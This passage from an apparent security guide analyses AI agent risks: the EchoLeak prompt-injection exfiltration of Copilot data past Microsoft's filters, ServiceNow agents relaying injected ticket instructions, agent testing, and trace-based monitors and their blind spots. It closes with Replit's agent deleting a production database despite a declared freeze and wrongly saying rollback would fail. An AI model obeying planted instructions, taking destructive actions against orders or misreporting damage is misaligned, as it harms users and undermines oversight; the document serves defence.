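Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that this was enough to get data out. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the outsider's email, and the model follows the instructions in it. The resulting answer, which need not mention the email, makes the employee's browser send internal information to the attacker's server. The attack is called "zero-click"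 because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, but they do have to use Copilot. The threat model in *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, assumes a victim who uses it at least occasionally.

The path crosses three trust boundaries. First, a stranger's text enters the model's input next to internal documents. Second, that text influences what the model does with those documents, which the stranger has no right to read. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". Third, the data leaves through the browser. Microsoft had a classifier at the first boundary to catch prompt injection. At the third, it had a filter that removed outside links from answers and a list of approved sites from which Copilot's page could load content. Aim Labs got past all three defences. Ravia mentions no defence at the second boundary.

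Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers published on 11 June. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that customers did not need to act and that there was no evidence of malicious exploitation. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed a stronger claim, that no customers were affected. To check it, a customer would need logs of the messages Copilot retrieved and the addresses its answers contained.

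### ServiceNow: an agent that could call in another

Companies use ServiceNow's platform to handle IT requests, among other things, and its Now Assist agents can pass work to one another. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software security company AppOmni, found that the agents could pass on tasks that an attacker had written. AppOmni lists three conditions for this, all of them defaults: the chosen model supports agent discovery, agents published to the same channel join the same team, and each published agent is discoverable by the others.

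Costello tested two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One sorts and summarises support tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. He used an account that could not read other people's tickets to submit a ticket containing instructions. When the administrator had the first agent process it, that agent brought in the second, which copied a confidential ticket's contents into Costello's ticket. In other tests, he obtained the administrator role and had agents email records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

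By default, these agents act with the permissions of whoever started them, so the boundary that failed was between the person who wrote the ticket and the person who ran the agent. This is the confused deputy problem from the expense agent, with a second agent involved. A reviewer who looked only at the summarising agent's tools would have found none that could change a record.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make it clearer. Costello, quoted in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025), agreed that it "isn't a bug in the AI" and found it alarming for that reason. ServiceNow's position is reasonable, since administrators can change the settings involved and, according to AppOmni, the attack succeeds only when the agents' tools can run without a person's approval. But the platform groups agents automatically, often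 without users noticing, and customers who had switched on the injection protection could easily have assumed they were protected. AppOmni sells monitoring for this problem, so it has an interest in raising the alarm, though ServiceNow did not dispute how the agents behave. Because ServiceNow considers the behaviour intended, customers can't expect a patch.

### What each customer could have known beforehand

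| Where to look | Copilot | Now Assist |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's documentation | Which kinds of company data Copilot searches | Agent discovery exists, though ServiceNow clarified its text only after AppOmni's report |
| Administrator's settings | Who can use Copilot, and what each of them can open | Each agent's team, whether it is discoverable, and which tools run without approval |
| Tests from outside | Whether a harmless marked email changes an answer, and which sites the browser then contacts | Whether an agent run by a test administrator acts on text in another user's ticket |
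| Hidden | How Copilot selects passages, and what Microsoft's classifier misses | How the platform picks an agent to call, and when the model will obey text in a record |

A ServiceNow customer could have found nearly the whole attack path in its own settings. But it would have been hard to know that those settings mattered because, according to Costello, even most administrators don't know about the two background components that match agents to tasks.

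Copilot's customers were in a worse position. Even Aim Labs didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked and had to find an approach by trial and error. Ravia believes no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. That seems fair, but the damage still depended on how many files the customer let each employee open.

### Modelling by assumption

A customer can't know when a vendor's model will follow instructions in a stranger's text, but it can build a threat model that doesn't depend on knowing. The customer's team treats the agent as a closed box and lists every input, all the data the agent can read, every action it can take and every form its output can take. The team then assumes that any input can steer any permitted action, and asks what would limit the effect. An agent with four inputs and five actions gives 20 input-action pairs to check.

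There is good evidence for this assumption. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to steer agents through emails, files and web pages. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also hid it from the user. Attempts succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

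These rates are higher than an ordinary outsider would achieve, because participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call to aim for. Newer models have also replaced those tested. But an attacker can send more than one message. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A threat model should therefore not treat the model's refusal as a security boundary.

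For Copilot as it was in early 2025, the team's notes might have looked like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The employee's questions, email from anyone, shared files, Teams messages |
| Data | All mail, files, sites and chats that the employee can open |
| Actions | Search the data and write an answer |
| Outputs | Text, links and images, which a browser displays |
| Limits outside the model | The employee's permissions, the link filter, the browser's list of approved sites |

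Microsoft's injection classifier isn't among the limits, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until it passes.

Pairing "email from anyone" with "search the data" and "images" gives the outline of the EchoLeak path, in which a stranger's text selects internal data and the browser sends it out. The team would then have examined the three limits. Permissions restrict how much can leak but don't stop it. The link filter belongs to Microsoft, so a customer can only test it. Browsers receive the list of approved sites with the page, so the team could have read it. The list had more than two dozen entries, several of which covered every address under a large Microsoft service. Nobody outside Microsoft could have confirmed that none of those services would forward a request elsewhere, and the attack used one that did.

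So the method would have exposed the path, though not the particular gaps in Microsoft's filters. This is easier to say in hindsight, and a team that forgot to list images among the outputs would have missed the zero-click version. But the pattern was already known. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks seen in a dozen products and an example of his "lethal trifecta".

Now Assist shows how the method can fail. A team that listed only the summarising agent's own tools would have concluded that a malicious ticket could at worst produce a bad summary. The list also has to include the tools of every agent it can call, directly or through other agents. If 12 agents share one team and all are discoverable, there are 132 possible calls from one to another (12 × 11), and any agent can use the most powerful one's tools by calling it. Splitting them into four teams of three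 leaves 24 possible calls.

The method also flags every assistant that reads outside email and displays images, even those whose vendors have closed the path properly. A team with 50 such products still needs to rank them by what they could leak.

### Testing an agent through conversation alone

The team has to talk to the agent to learn how it behaves, because worst-case assumptions don't show that. Ideally, they do this in a test account with invented data and with the vendor's permission.

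Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, built a tester called AgentEval that only sends messages and reads replies. It tests agents in four steps:

1. A language model plays a customer in 12 conversations of up to six turns each, to learn what the agent does.
2. The tester sorts the replies into activities, such as asking for confirmation, and draws a graph of which activity follows which.
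3. For each activity, a model writes tests that approach it wrongly, for example by withdrawing a request just before the agent should confirm it.
4. The tester plays each test in a fresh session, and a separate model judges the conversation as a pass, a fail or inconclusive.

The researchers tried it on four customer-service agents from a public benchmark, for an airline, a shop, a telecoms company and a bank. Up to 50 of these boundary tests per agent covered 39 to 46 different rules on average. One round took from 36 minutes to 1 hour 48 minutes and used about 1,100 to 2,100 model calls and 6.5 to 76 million tokens (the text fragments providers charge for). At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, a round would cost about $7 to $76.

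Some of the faults it found would matter to a security team. The airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. When given the wrong details for a replacement card, the bank's agent read out the correct ones, including the security code. The shop's agent refused to show someone else's order but revealed the owner's user ID and part of the address.

A person still has to check the results. Across all the rounds, which also included ordinary functional tests, a second model with access to the agents' source code labelled 150 of the judge's reported failures as real. The researchers checked these by hand and could confirm only 86. The published false-alarm rates for boundary tests, 3% to 7%, rely on the second model's labels, so the true rates are probably higher.

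To measure what the tests miss, the researchers planted faults in the agents. On average, AgentEval caught 28 of 32 faults in the agents' written rules but only 17 of 29 in their tools. These figures overstate how many faults AgentEval catches, because the researchers chose rules and tools that an existing test already involved. Many of the same researchers later compared AgentEval with a newer method in *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In that comparison, AgentEval's tests caught five of eight planted policy faults in the airline agent and two of eight in the shop agent, while the new method's caught eight and four. The new method also ran more than three times as many tests, which may explain part of its lead.

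AdaT² uses the explanations that agents often give when they refuse a request. If the bank's agent says it needs two personal details before raising a card's limit, the tester notes the rule and then tries with only one detail. In one experiment, it had 126 such statements and 91 ways to vary a test, which make 11,466 combinations. A run could try 400 of them, or about 3.5%.

Both methods infer what is normal from the agent's own behaviour, so they can treat a constant fault as a rule. ServiceNow described agents calling one another as ordinary behaviour, and a tester that explored Now Assist this way might well have recorded it as such.

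A tester who sees only the conversation also cannot detect an effect that leaves no sign in it. An EchoLeak answer could look ordinary while the browser was sending data elsewhere. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted marker that helps with this. A tester from Tencent asks the agent to fetch a page containing a secret token, and if the token appears in the reply, the agent has certainly made the request. The same tester tries mild probes before aggressive ones, stops once it has confirmed a given type of fault, and reports how many exchanges the test took. For Copilot, the team would also have to record the browser's connections, because the evidence would be there rather than in the reply.

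### When the vendor changes the model

An agent that passes fifty tests in a row on one kind of request could still fail up to about 6% of the time (3 / 50) on such requests. This estimate applies only while the agent stays the same, so it no longer holds once the vendor replaces the model.

A newer model isn't reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell for five and rose for four, by as much as 22.8 percentage points. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time on one model and 8.19% of the time on its point release, although he used a different attacking model for the second.

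Customers may not know that anything has changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, note that providers rarely expose version identifiers or detailed descriptions of their updates. In their small trial, a database function written by one model passed every test, but the version the same model wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect an unannounced change, but identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so the failure could have been chance.

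One proposal is for customers to write down the behaviour they require, test each category of risk separately and block any update that scores below a threshold. This works for a company that calls a model directly and can stay on the old version, but a Copilot customer doesn't have that option. If a test fails after an update, the customer can only restrict what the agent can access, for instance by disconnecting a source, until the vendor responds. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event, so customers of a hosted agent need some way to detect updates.

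Conversation can help here too. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a classifier that identified which of six known models was behind an agent with 98% accuracy, after a few turns of ordinary talk. They also trained a program to decide whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same hidden instructions. Its score is the probability that it ranks a matching pair above a non-matching one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. A customer could save 50 conversations now and compare them with 50 next month to check whether the agent has changed. But White and colleagues tested the program on different agents, and a small update to a single agent may be harder to detect. A customer can also look for changes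 in the agent's actions in the logs.

### What the customer can control

| Control | Effect on the EchoLeak path | Effect on the Now Assist path |
|---|---|---|
| Data permissions | Less data can leak | Less data can leak if the person who runs the agent has a limited account |
| Connected sources | Fewer places for hostile text and secrets to meet | Fewer records written by strangers reach the agent |
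| Agent grouping | None | Harmless agents can't call powerful ones |
| Approval of actions | None, since Copilot only wrote an answer | A person sees the change before it happens |
| Outbound links and email | Little, since the first request went to a Microsoft address | Stops the emails but not the copying between tickets |

The last row shows why relying on a web filter is risky. Most companies that use Microsoft 365 have to allow Microsoft's addresses, and in the ServiceNow test with two tickets, the data never left the platform.

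For Now Assist, AppOmni recommends using small teams of agents, each with a single task, and requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send email. It also advises checking that nobody has turned on the setting, off by default, that lets all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them is allowed to. These measures limit what the injection can do but don't prevent it, so they remain useful even after ServiceNow changes its model.

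A contract can require the vendor to disclose some of what the customer can't see. The most useful term is advance notice of changes to the model, the agent's instructions, its tools and its default settings, with a version identifier that the customer can put in its inventory. The vendor should give the same notice for a changed default as for a new model, since defaults alone made the Now Assist agents discoverable. The contract should also allow the customer to run its own tests and provide an account to run them in.

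Customers need to keep logs long enough to cover the gap between a flaw's discovery and its publication. The researchers knew about EchoLeak in January, and the public learned of it in June. A customer that kept 90 days of logs could have looked back from 11 June only to 13 March, with no record of the first weeks after the report. Microsoft had good reason not to announce an open flaw, so earlier notice was unlikely. A small customer probably can't negotiate any of these terms with a company the size of Microsoft, but it can compare what vendors already offer before connecting its mailboxes to one of them.

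## Learning what an agent does from its logs: experiments with behaviour models

Besides investigating breaches, a security team with enough logs can work out how often an agent takes each step and estimate how likely it is to do something harmful. This doesn't require design documents, so it suits agents that somebody else built. But a behaviour model can only describe recorded steps, and an ordinary log of tool calls can miss the step that did the damage.

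### What each record shows

| Record | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | The text that went to the language model, and its replies | Whether anything happened afterwards |
| Tool calls | Each tool the agent called, with the inputs and result | What a script did after the tool started it |
| System calls (a program's requests to the operating system) | Programs started and files opened | Why the agent did it |
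| Network connections | The address, the time and the amount of data | The content, if the connection is encrypted |
| Records in the target system | The change itself, such as a new bank account | The text that led the agent to make it |

Suppose hidden instructions in a CV make the CV agent use its scripting tool to send a file to an outside server. The tool log records only that a script ran successfully. The operating system's log records the file and the connection but not the CV. The log of model calls contains the CV's text but no proof that a file left the company. An investigator needs all three logs and a way to match their entries. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says that matched records can also show whether a failure began in the source material, a tool, the agent's memory or its later reasoning.

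### Observing an agent from the operating system

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this matching without changing the agent. The tool uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. One of these programs reads the agent's prompts and replies in the encryption library, where they are in plain text. Another records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes.

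AgentSight links a language model's reply to the actions that followed by checking which program started which, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in the action. A separate language model then reads the linked record and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

To measure how much AgentSight slows an agent, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Code three programming jobs and ran each one three times with AgentSight and three times without. Examining a code repository took 3.4% longer with AgentSight, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling a repository 0.4% longer. The advertised overhead of "less than 3%" is the mean of these, 2.9%, although two of the three jobs exceeded 3%. The overhead is small, but there were too few runs to measure it precisely.

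There is less evidence on detection. In one staged attack, a project's instructions led a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second language model correctly identified an attack. In two other demonstrations, AgentSight found an agent repeating a failed web search and a team of six agents delaying one another. The researchers report no false-alarm rate, so a company can't tell from these cases how often AgentSight would flag a harmless agent.

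AgentSight has to run on the same machine as the agent, so a customer can't use it on an agent in a vendor's cloud. It could also lose track of an agent that schedules a script to run overnight, because the system's scheduler, rather than the agent, would start the script long after the language model's reply.

### From traces to probabilities

Most of the behaviour models that researchers have learned from traces are Markov chains. A Markov chain has a set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to every other state. A team can build one in four steps:

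1. Choose the states, such as "checked the policy" or "paid the claim".
2. Go through the traces and count how often each state follows each other state.
3. Divide each count by the number of times the agent left the starting state.
4. Use these probabilities to calculate the chance of reaching an unwanted state.

Suppose finance has given the expense agent a new tool for correcting payee details. After such a correction, the agent should make a second check before it pays. The team has traces of 1,000 runs and wants to know how often the agent skips that check.

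| From | To | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim received | Policy check | 950 of 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Policy check | Edit payee details | 19 of 950 | 0.02 |
| Edit payee details | Pay without a second check | 3 of 19 | 0.158 |

If this is the only route to an unchecked payment, the chance that a new claim ends in one is

0.95 × 0.02 × 3/19 = 0.003

or three in 1,000. The team could have found this figure by counting the three bad runs. The chain is more useful once a run is under way, because it gives a separate estimate for every state. The risk is 0.3% when the claim arrives, and it rises to about 16% once the agent has edited the payee details. A monitor could step in at that point, before any money leaves.

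The chain can also estimate the risk of a route that has not yet gone wrong. If the agent starts going directly from a new claim to an edit in 1% of runs, the chain predicts unchecked payments in a further 0.16% of all runs (0.01 × 3/19). When an agent can return to an earlier state, simple multiplication no longer works. The team then needs an equation for each state:

h(s) = the sum of P(s → t) × h(t) over every next state t

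Here h(s) is the chance of eventually reaching the unwanted state from state s, and P(s → t) is the probability of moving from s to t. h is 1 for the unwanted state and 0 for a safe ending. A computer can solve these equations together.

These estimates can be much less certain than they look. With only 19 edits, a 95% confidence interval for the 16% runs from about 3% to 40%. Steps that never appear in the traces get an estimate of zero, which makes them seem impossible. Laplace smoothing, a common remedy, adds one to the count of every possible next step. If none of the 19 edits had led to an unchecked payment and there were two possible next steps, the estimate would be 1/21, or about 5%, instead of zero.

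### When the present state is not enough

A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the present state. Suppose 16 of the 19 edits followed requests from company accounts, three followed requests from outside addresses, and only those three led to unchecked payments. The chain gives every edit a 16% risk of leading to an unchecked payment, although in these traces the risk was zero for company accounts and 100% for outside addresses.

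The overall figure of 0.3% is still correct for those 1,000 runs because it averages over their mix of senders. But if the next 1,000 runs include 12 edits for outside addresses and 16 for company accounts, the chain will predict about four unchecked payments (28 × 3/19), while the actual number will be 12 if the agent treats outside requests as it did before.

The team can fix this by splitting "edit payee details" into two states, one for each kind of sender. But each new state has fewer observations, and three runs are too few to establish a rate of 100%. Adding details indefinitely is also impractical, because ten yes-or-no facts about a run can produce 1,024 states (2¹⁰).

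Statistical tests can reveal some failures of the assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a program that builds a Markov chain from traces and tests whether it fits. One test compares how many steps successful runs take in the traces and in the chain. Another checks whether using the previous state as well as the present one improves predictions enough to justify a more complicated model.

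The researchers generated 15 sets of artificial traces in which the next step depended on the previous step as well as the current one. The timing test accepted the simple chain for all 15 sets, while the memory test rejected it every time. Together, the two tests correctly accepted it for all 30 sets in which one step of memory was enough. The researchers note that these results don't prove that real agents' traces fit a Markov chain.

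Even the better test would miss the problem with the expense agent. All 19 edits came after a policy check, so adding the previous state gives no information about the sender. The team has to know that the sender matters and record who the sender is.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the agent's actions and their results into categories. An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the runs in a tree and merges points that lead to similar futures. Alergia can treat two edits as separate states if their different histories lead to different futures, provided the categories include the difference. This reduces the need to choose states by hand, but a person still has to check that the language model's categories make sense.

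The same difficulty affects security checks that examine one tool call at a time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a public collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a series of harmless calls leads up to a harmful last step. A check that can't consider earlier calls may not flag the attack until that last call, if at all.

### What the experiments found

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates its behaviour model while the agent runs. Koohestani demonstrates it on RepairAgent, an agent with 14 tools for fixing software faults. The model separates the action the agent chooses from the uncertain result, such as whether a test passes. AgentGuard can then estimate the chance of a successful repair and the number of cycles remaining. A very high number of remaining cycles suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop.

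The paper shows that such a system can be built, but it reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with another monitor. Developers must define the states by hand, and Koohestani warns that checking the whole model repeatedly could take a lot of computation for a complex agent. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, later work by Koohestani and others uses decision trees to create the states from an agent's logs.

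Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, did measure the results of intervening. Their monitor, first published as *Pro2Guard* (2025), learns a Markov chain before deployment and doesn't update it afterwards. An expert defines the unsafe states, such as a stove that is on while the agent has been out of the kitchen for too long. At each step, the monitor calculates the chance that the run will stay safe. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

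The researchers tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent that used the small language model GPT-4o-mini. They learned each task's chain from 30 traces. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Intervention | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 68 |
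| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 60 |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 52 |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 26 |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 25 |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 29 |

The strictest setting reduces unsafe runs by 94%, but the agent then completes only about one task in ten. The number of unsafe runs is a poor measure by itself, since an agent that did nothing would have none. The warning looks more useful, because with it the agent completes more than four times as many tasks, with only slightly more unsafe runs per completed task. But the warning only works if the agent follows it, and an agent that is already following an attacker's instructions may not.

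The table compares ProbGuard only with no monitoring. The researchers also compared it with AgentSpec, which enforces written rules, but they reported a 12% reduction in token use and no safety comparison. A few good rules might therefore have prevented as many unsafe runs as ProbGuard did.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, which produced false alarms on every safe run. The false alarm rate fell to 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and to zero at 0.3. At 0.3, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in one scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation.

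There were also too few traces for a formal guarantee. To be 95% confident that a household estimate was within ten percentage points of the truth, the researchers would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 traces, instead of the 30 they had. They acknowledge this and add that no number of traces would correct a chain whose states leave out something important.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues have since learned models from many more agents (*Automata from Agent Traces*, 2026). They used 12 public collections of traces from agents that write software, browse websites, serve customers or do other tasks. Their method gives each type of action one state, which produced models with 7 to 43 states. The models could replay nearly all the traces the researchers had held back, but rejected random sequences of the same actions.

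The models also helped to predict which runs would fail, meaning that the agent didn't complete its task. In the best collection, the method ranked a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for finding unreliable agents, but an attacker's run can look like a success. For example, the expense agent may process a claim correctly and also send someone's bank details to a stranger.

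Cho and colleagues calculate that it takes about 693 traces to be 95% sure of seeing all 51 transitions in one coding agent's model, if each appears in at least 1% of runs. For transitions that appear in one run in 10,000, the same formula gives about 69,300. Security teams usually care most about these rare steps, and a model built from a few hundred runs will probably not contain them.

The method also deletes most transitions that occur only once. This makes sense for a description of typical behaviour, and a monitor would still treat such a transition as new if it happened again. But in an audit of the expense agent, the deletion could hide the only unchecked payment. The team should list the transitions that occur only once before it simplifies the model.

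Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether a learned model contains useful knowledge. They recorded 20 runs of a security-testing agent on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, then gave a smaller language model advice drawn from the results. The smaller model succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts with the best form of advice, three with no advice, and one with the worst form. Learned models can evidently capture how an agent works, so a company should protect them as it protects the traces. But none of these experiments measured how well a learned model detects an attacker in a company's own agent.

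### How little silence proves

Suppose the team has watched 1,000 runs and found nothing wrong. If each run independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that runs 10,000 times a day could still go wrong about 30 times a day.

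Dividing three by the number of clean runs, as in the earlier examples, gives nearly the same limit. To be 95% confident that an agent goes wrong no more than once a day on average, the team therefore needs three days without a bad run, however many runs the agent does each day. For a limit of once a month, it needs three months without a bad run.

The calculation assumes that the team notices every bad run. If its checks catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but *Measuring the Unmeasurable* notes that runs can share a prompt template, stored data or the difficulty of the task. If the 1,000 claims come from 50 employees and each person's claims always produce the same behaviour, the team has only 50 independent observations, and the limit rises to about 6%.

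As before, the limit doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't pick claims at random from ordinary traffic. An attacker who puts carefully written instructions in a receipt might succeed half the time, even if no ordinary receipt has ever caused a problem.

### When the agent changes

The team has to restart its count of clean runs whenever someone changes the language model, the instructions or a tool, because the old traces describe a different agent. The expense agent handles about 1,000 claims a week, so if finance edits its instructions every Monday, the team can never be confident that the current version's rate is below about 0.3%. The team should store the version of the language model, instructions and tools with every trace so it knows which traces it can combine.

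The team can look for unannounced changes by comparing how often the agent takes each step over time. If edits to payee details rise from 19 to 38 a week, the increase is probably not due to chance. But if unchecked payments rise from three to six, it could easily be. The most important steps are often too rare for the team to detect a change quickly.

Checking for new kinds of steps may not reveal a change of language model either. For one set of customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues built a single behaviour model from the traces of agents that used four different language models, and it could replay traces from all four. They conclude that, at least in those tasks, the harness shaped the possible sequences of steps more than the language model did. A new language model might use the same steps in the same order but take a dangerous one more often, so the team has to compare how often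 each step occurs as well as the order of steps.

A behaviour model that updates itself, as AgentGuard's does, stays up to date. But if an agent gradually skips more checks, the updates can make each increase look normal. A fixed model like ProbGuard's would keep comparing the agent with its original behaviour, but it would also raise false alarms after a legitimate change. A company can use both and have someone approve each new version of the fixed model. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most research on monitoring covers only local safeguards and doesn't connect them to the system's requirements or to evidence for auditors, so the company will probably have to set up this approval process itself.

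### Two thousand alarms for two bad runs

An accurate monitor can still overwhelm its users with false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 200,000 runs a day, two of which are bad. The monitor detects 99% of bad runs and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It would catch about two bad runs (2 × 0.99) and raise about 2,000 false alarms (199,998 × 0.01), so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 167 hours a day, which is eight hours of work for each of about 21 people.

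| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 200 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 20 | About 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 2 | About 1 in 2 |

Better detection hardly helps, since the monitor already catches nearly all the bad runs. The false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000 before half of the alarms are real. Showing that a monitor achieves this rate is also hard, because by the same rule of three, the team would need about 300,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. ProbGuard's rate of zero at its lowest threshold comes from safe runs in six driving scenarios.

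A company could have a second monitor check each alarm. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, only about 20 false alarms a day will remain. But if both monitors make mistakes on the same runs, all 2,000 will remain. This could well happen if the monitors use similar language models. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) combine unreliable checks to calculate an upper limit on the chance of a policy violation. The limit holds however the checks' errors are related.

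Monitoring fewer runs is often more effective. If all 200,000 runs were expense claims with the probabilities from the example, the agent would edit payee details in 3,800 of them (200,000 × 0.95 × 0.02). If both bad runs involve such an edit, a monitor that examines only those 3,800 runs will raise 38 false alarms instead of 2,000 and have the same chance of catching both.

For a known danger, the team may not need probabilities. It can write a rule that blocks any payment after an edit to payee details until a second check is done. Applying the rule requires the run's history, but not a prediction of what the agent will do next. A behaviour model is then most useful for discovering which sequences need a rule. In the example, the model would lead the team to the three unchecked payments, and the rule would then block a fourth.

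### Faults that look normal

Like the testers that learn from conversation, a behaviour model can learn a constant fault as a rule. If the expense agent has applied last year's policy since its first day, its corrected decisions may set off the alarm once someone updates the policy. The model can also learn an attacker's activity as normal if the attacker was already using the agent when the company began to collect traces.

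Attacks can also resemble ordinary work, as the requests made with stolen Drift tokens did. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) add in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that agents can cause harm through valid tool calls while trying to complete their task. If an agent reads customer records all day, a monitor is unlikely to flag one more, even if a stranger's instructions led the agent to read it.

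The team therefore has to compare the model with what the owner wants, not only with the agent's past. It can show the accounts-payable manager the agent's most common and rarest sequences and ask whether each is correct. The common ones deserve attention because a fault that affects every claim costs more than one that affects three. The team also needs to check labels such as "successful". If the developers counted every paid claim as a success, a model that predicts success will favour paying.

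### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

More complete traces contain more personal information. The expense agent's prompts include employees' names and receipts, and a receipt can reveal a medical appointment or where someone spent the weekend. A tool like AgentSight also captures anything else in the agent's conversations, including passwords people paste into them. If it sends the linked record to an outside language model for analysis, another company receives the same information.

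A behaviour model needs much less than this. Cho and colleagues reduce each message to a short label, such as the name of the tool that the agent called. If a company stored only these labels and deleted the text, it couldn't investigate an alarm properly or discover later that it should have recorded the sender. The expense agent's team, for example, would see a 16% risk but couldn't explain it.

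A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a short time, with access only for investigators, and the labels for much longer. The labels can include facts likely to matter, such as whether a request came from outside the company. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also marks each event with the type of personal data involved and the purpose of using it, so that software can check a whole run against European data protection law. Any time limit weakens security, though, because a flaw like EchoLeak can become public months after researchers report it.

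## Replit and Amazon Kiro, 2025: adding controls after an agent misused valid access

Traces can help a security team find a step that an agent should never take on its own, but the team still has to prevent that step while people depend on the agent. Replit and Amazon both added controls to do this after an agent misused access it already had. Neither incident required an attacker or a stolen credential.

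### A database deleted during a freeze

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for business software companies, was building an app with it. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held the project's live data. According to SaaStr, it contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

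Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had repeated it eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries returned empty results, the agent ran destructive commands. It then replied that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. That reply is weak evidence of the cause because it is more output from the same model. A log of the commands would be better evidence. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

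The agent could delete live data because Replit's apps used a single database for both development and production. Lemkin had assumed each had its own database. He would have seen the mistake in a data flow diagram, where the arrows from the agent and the live app would have ended at the same box.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit also improved its rollback, gave the agent access to the company's documentation and began building a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

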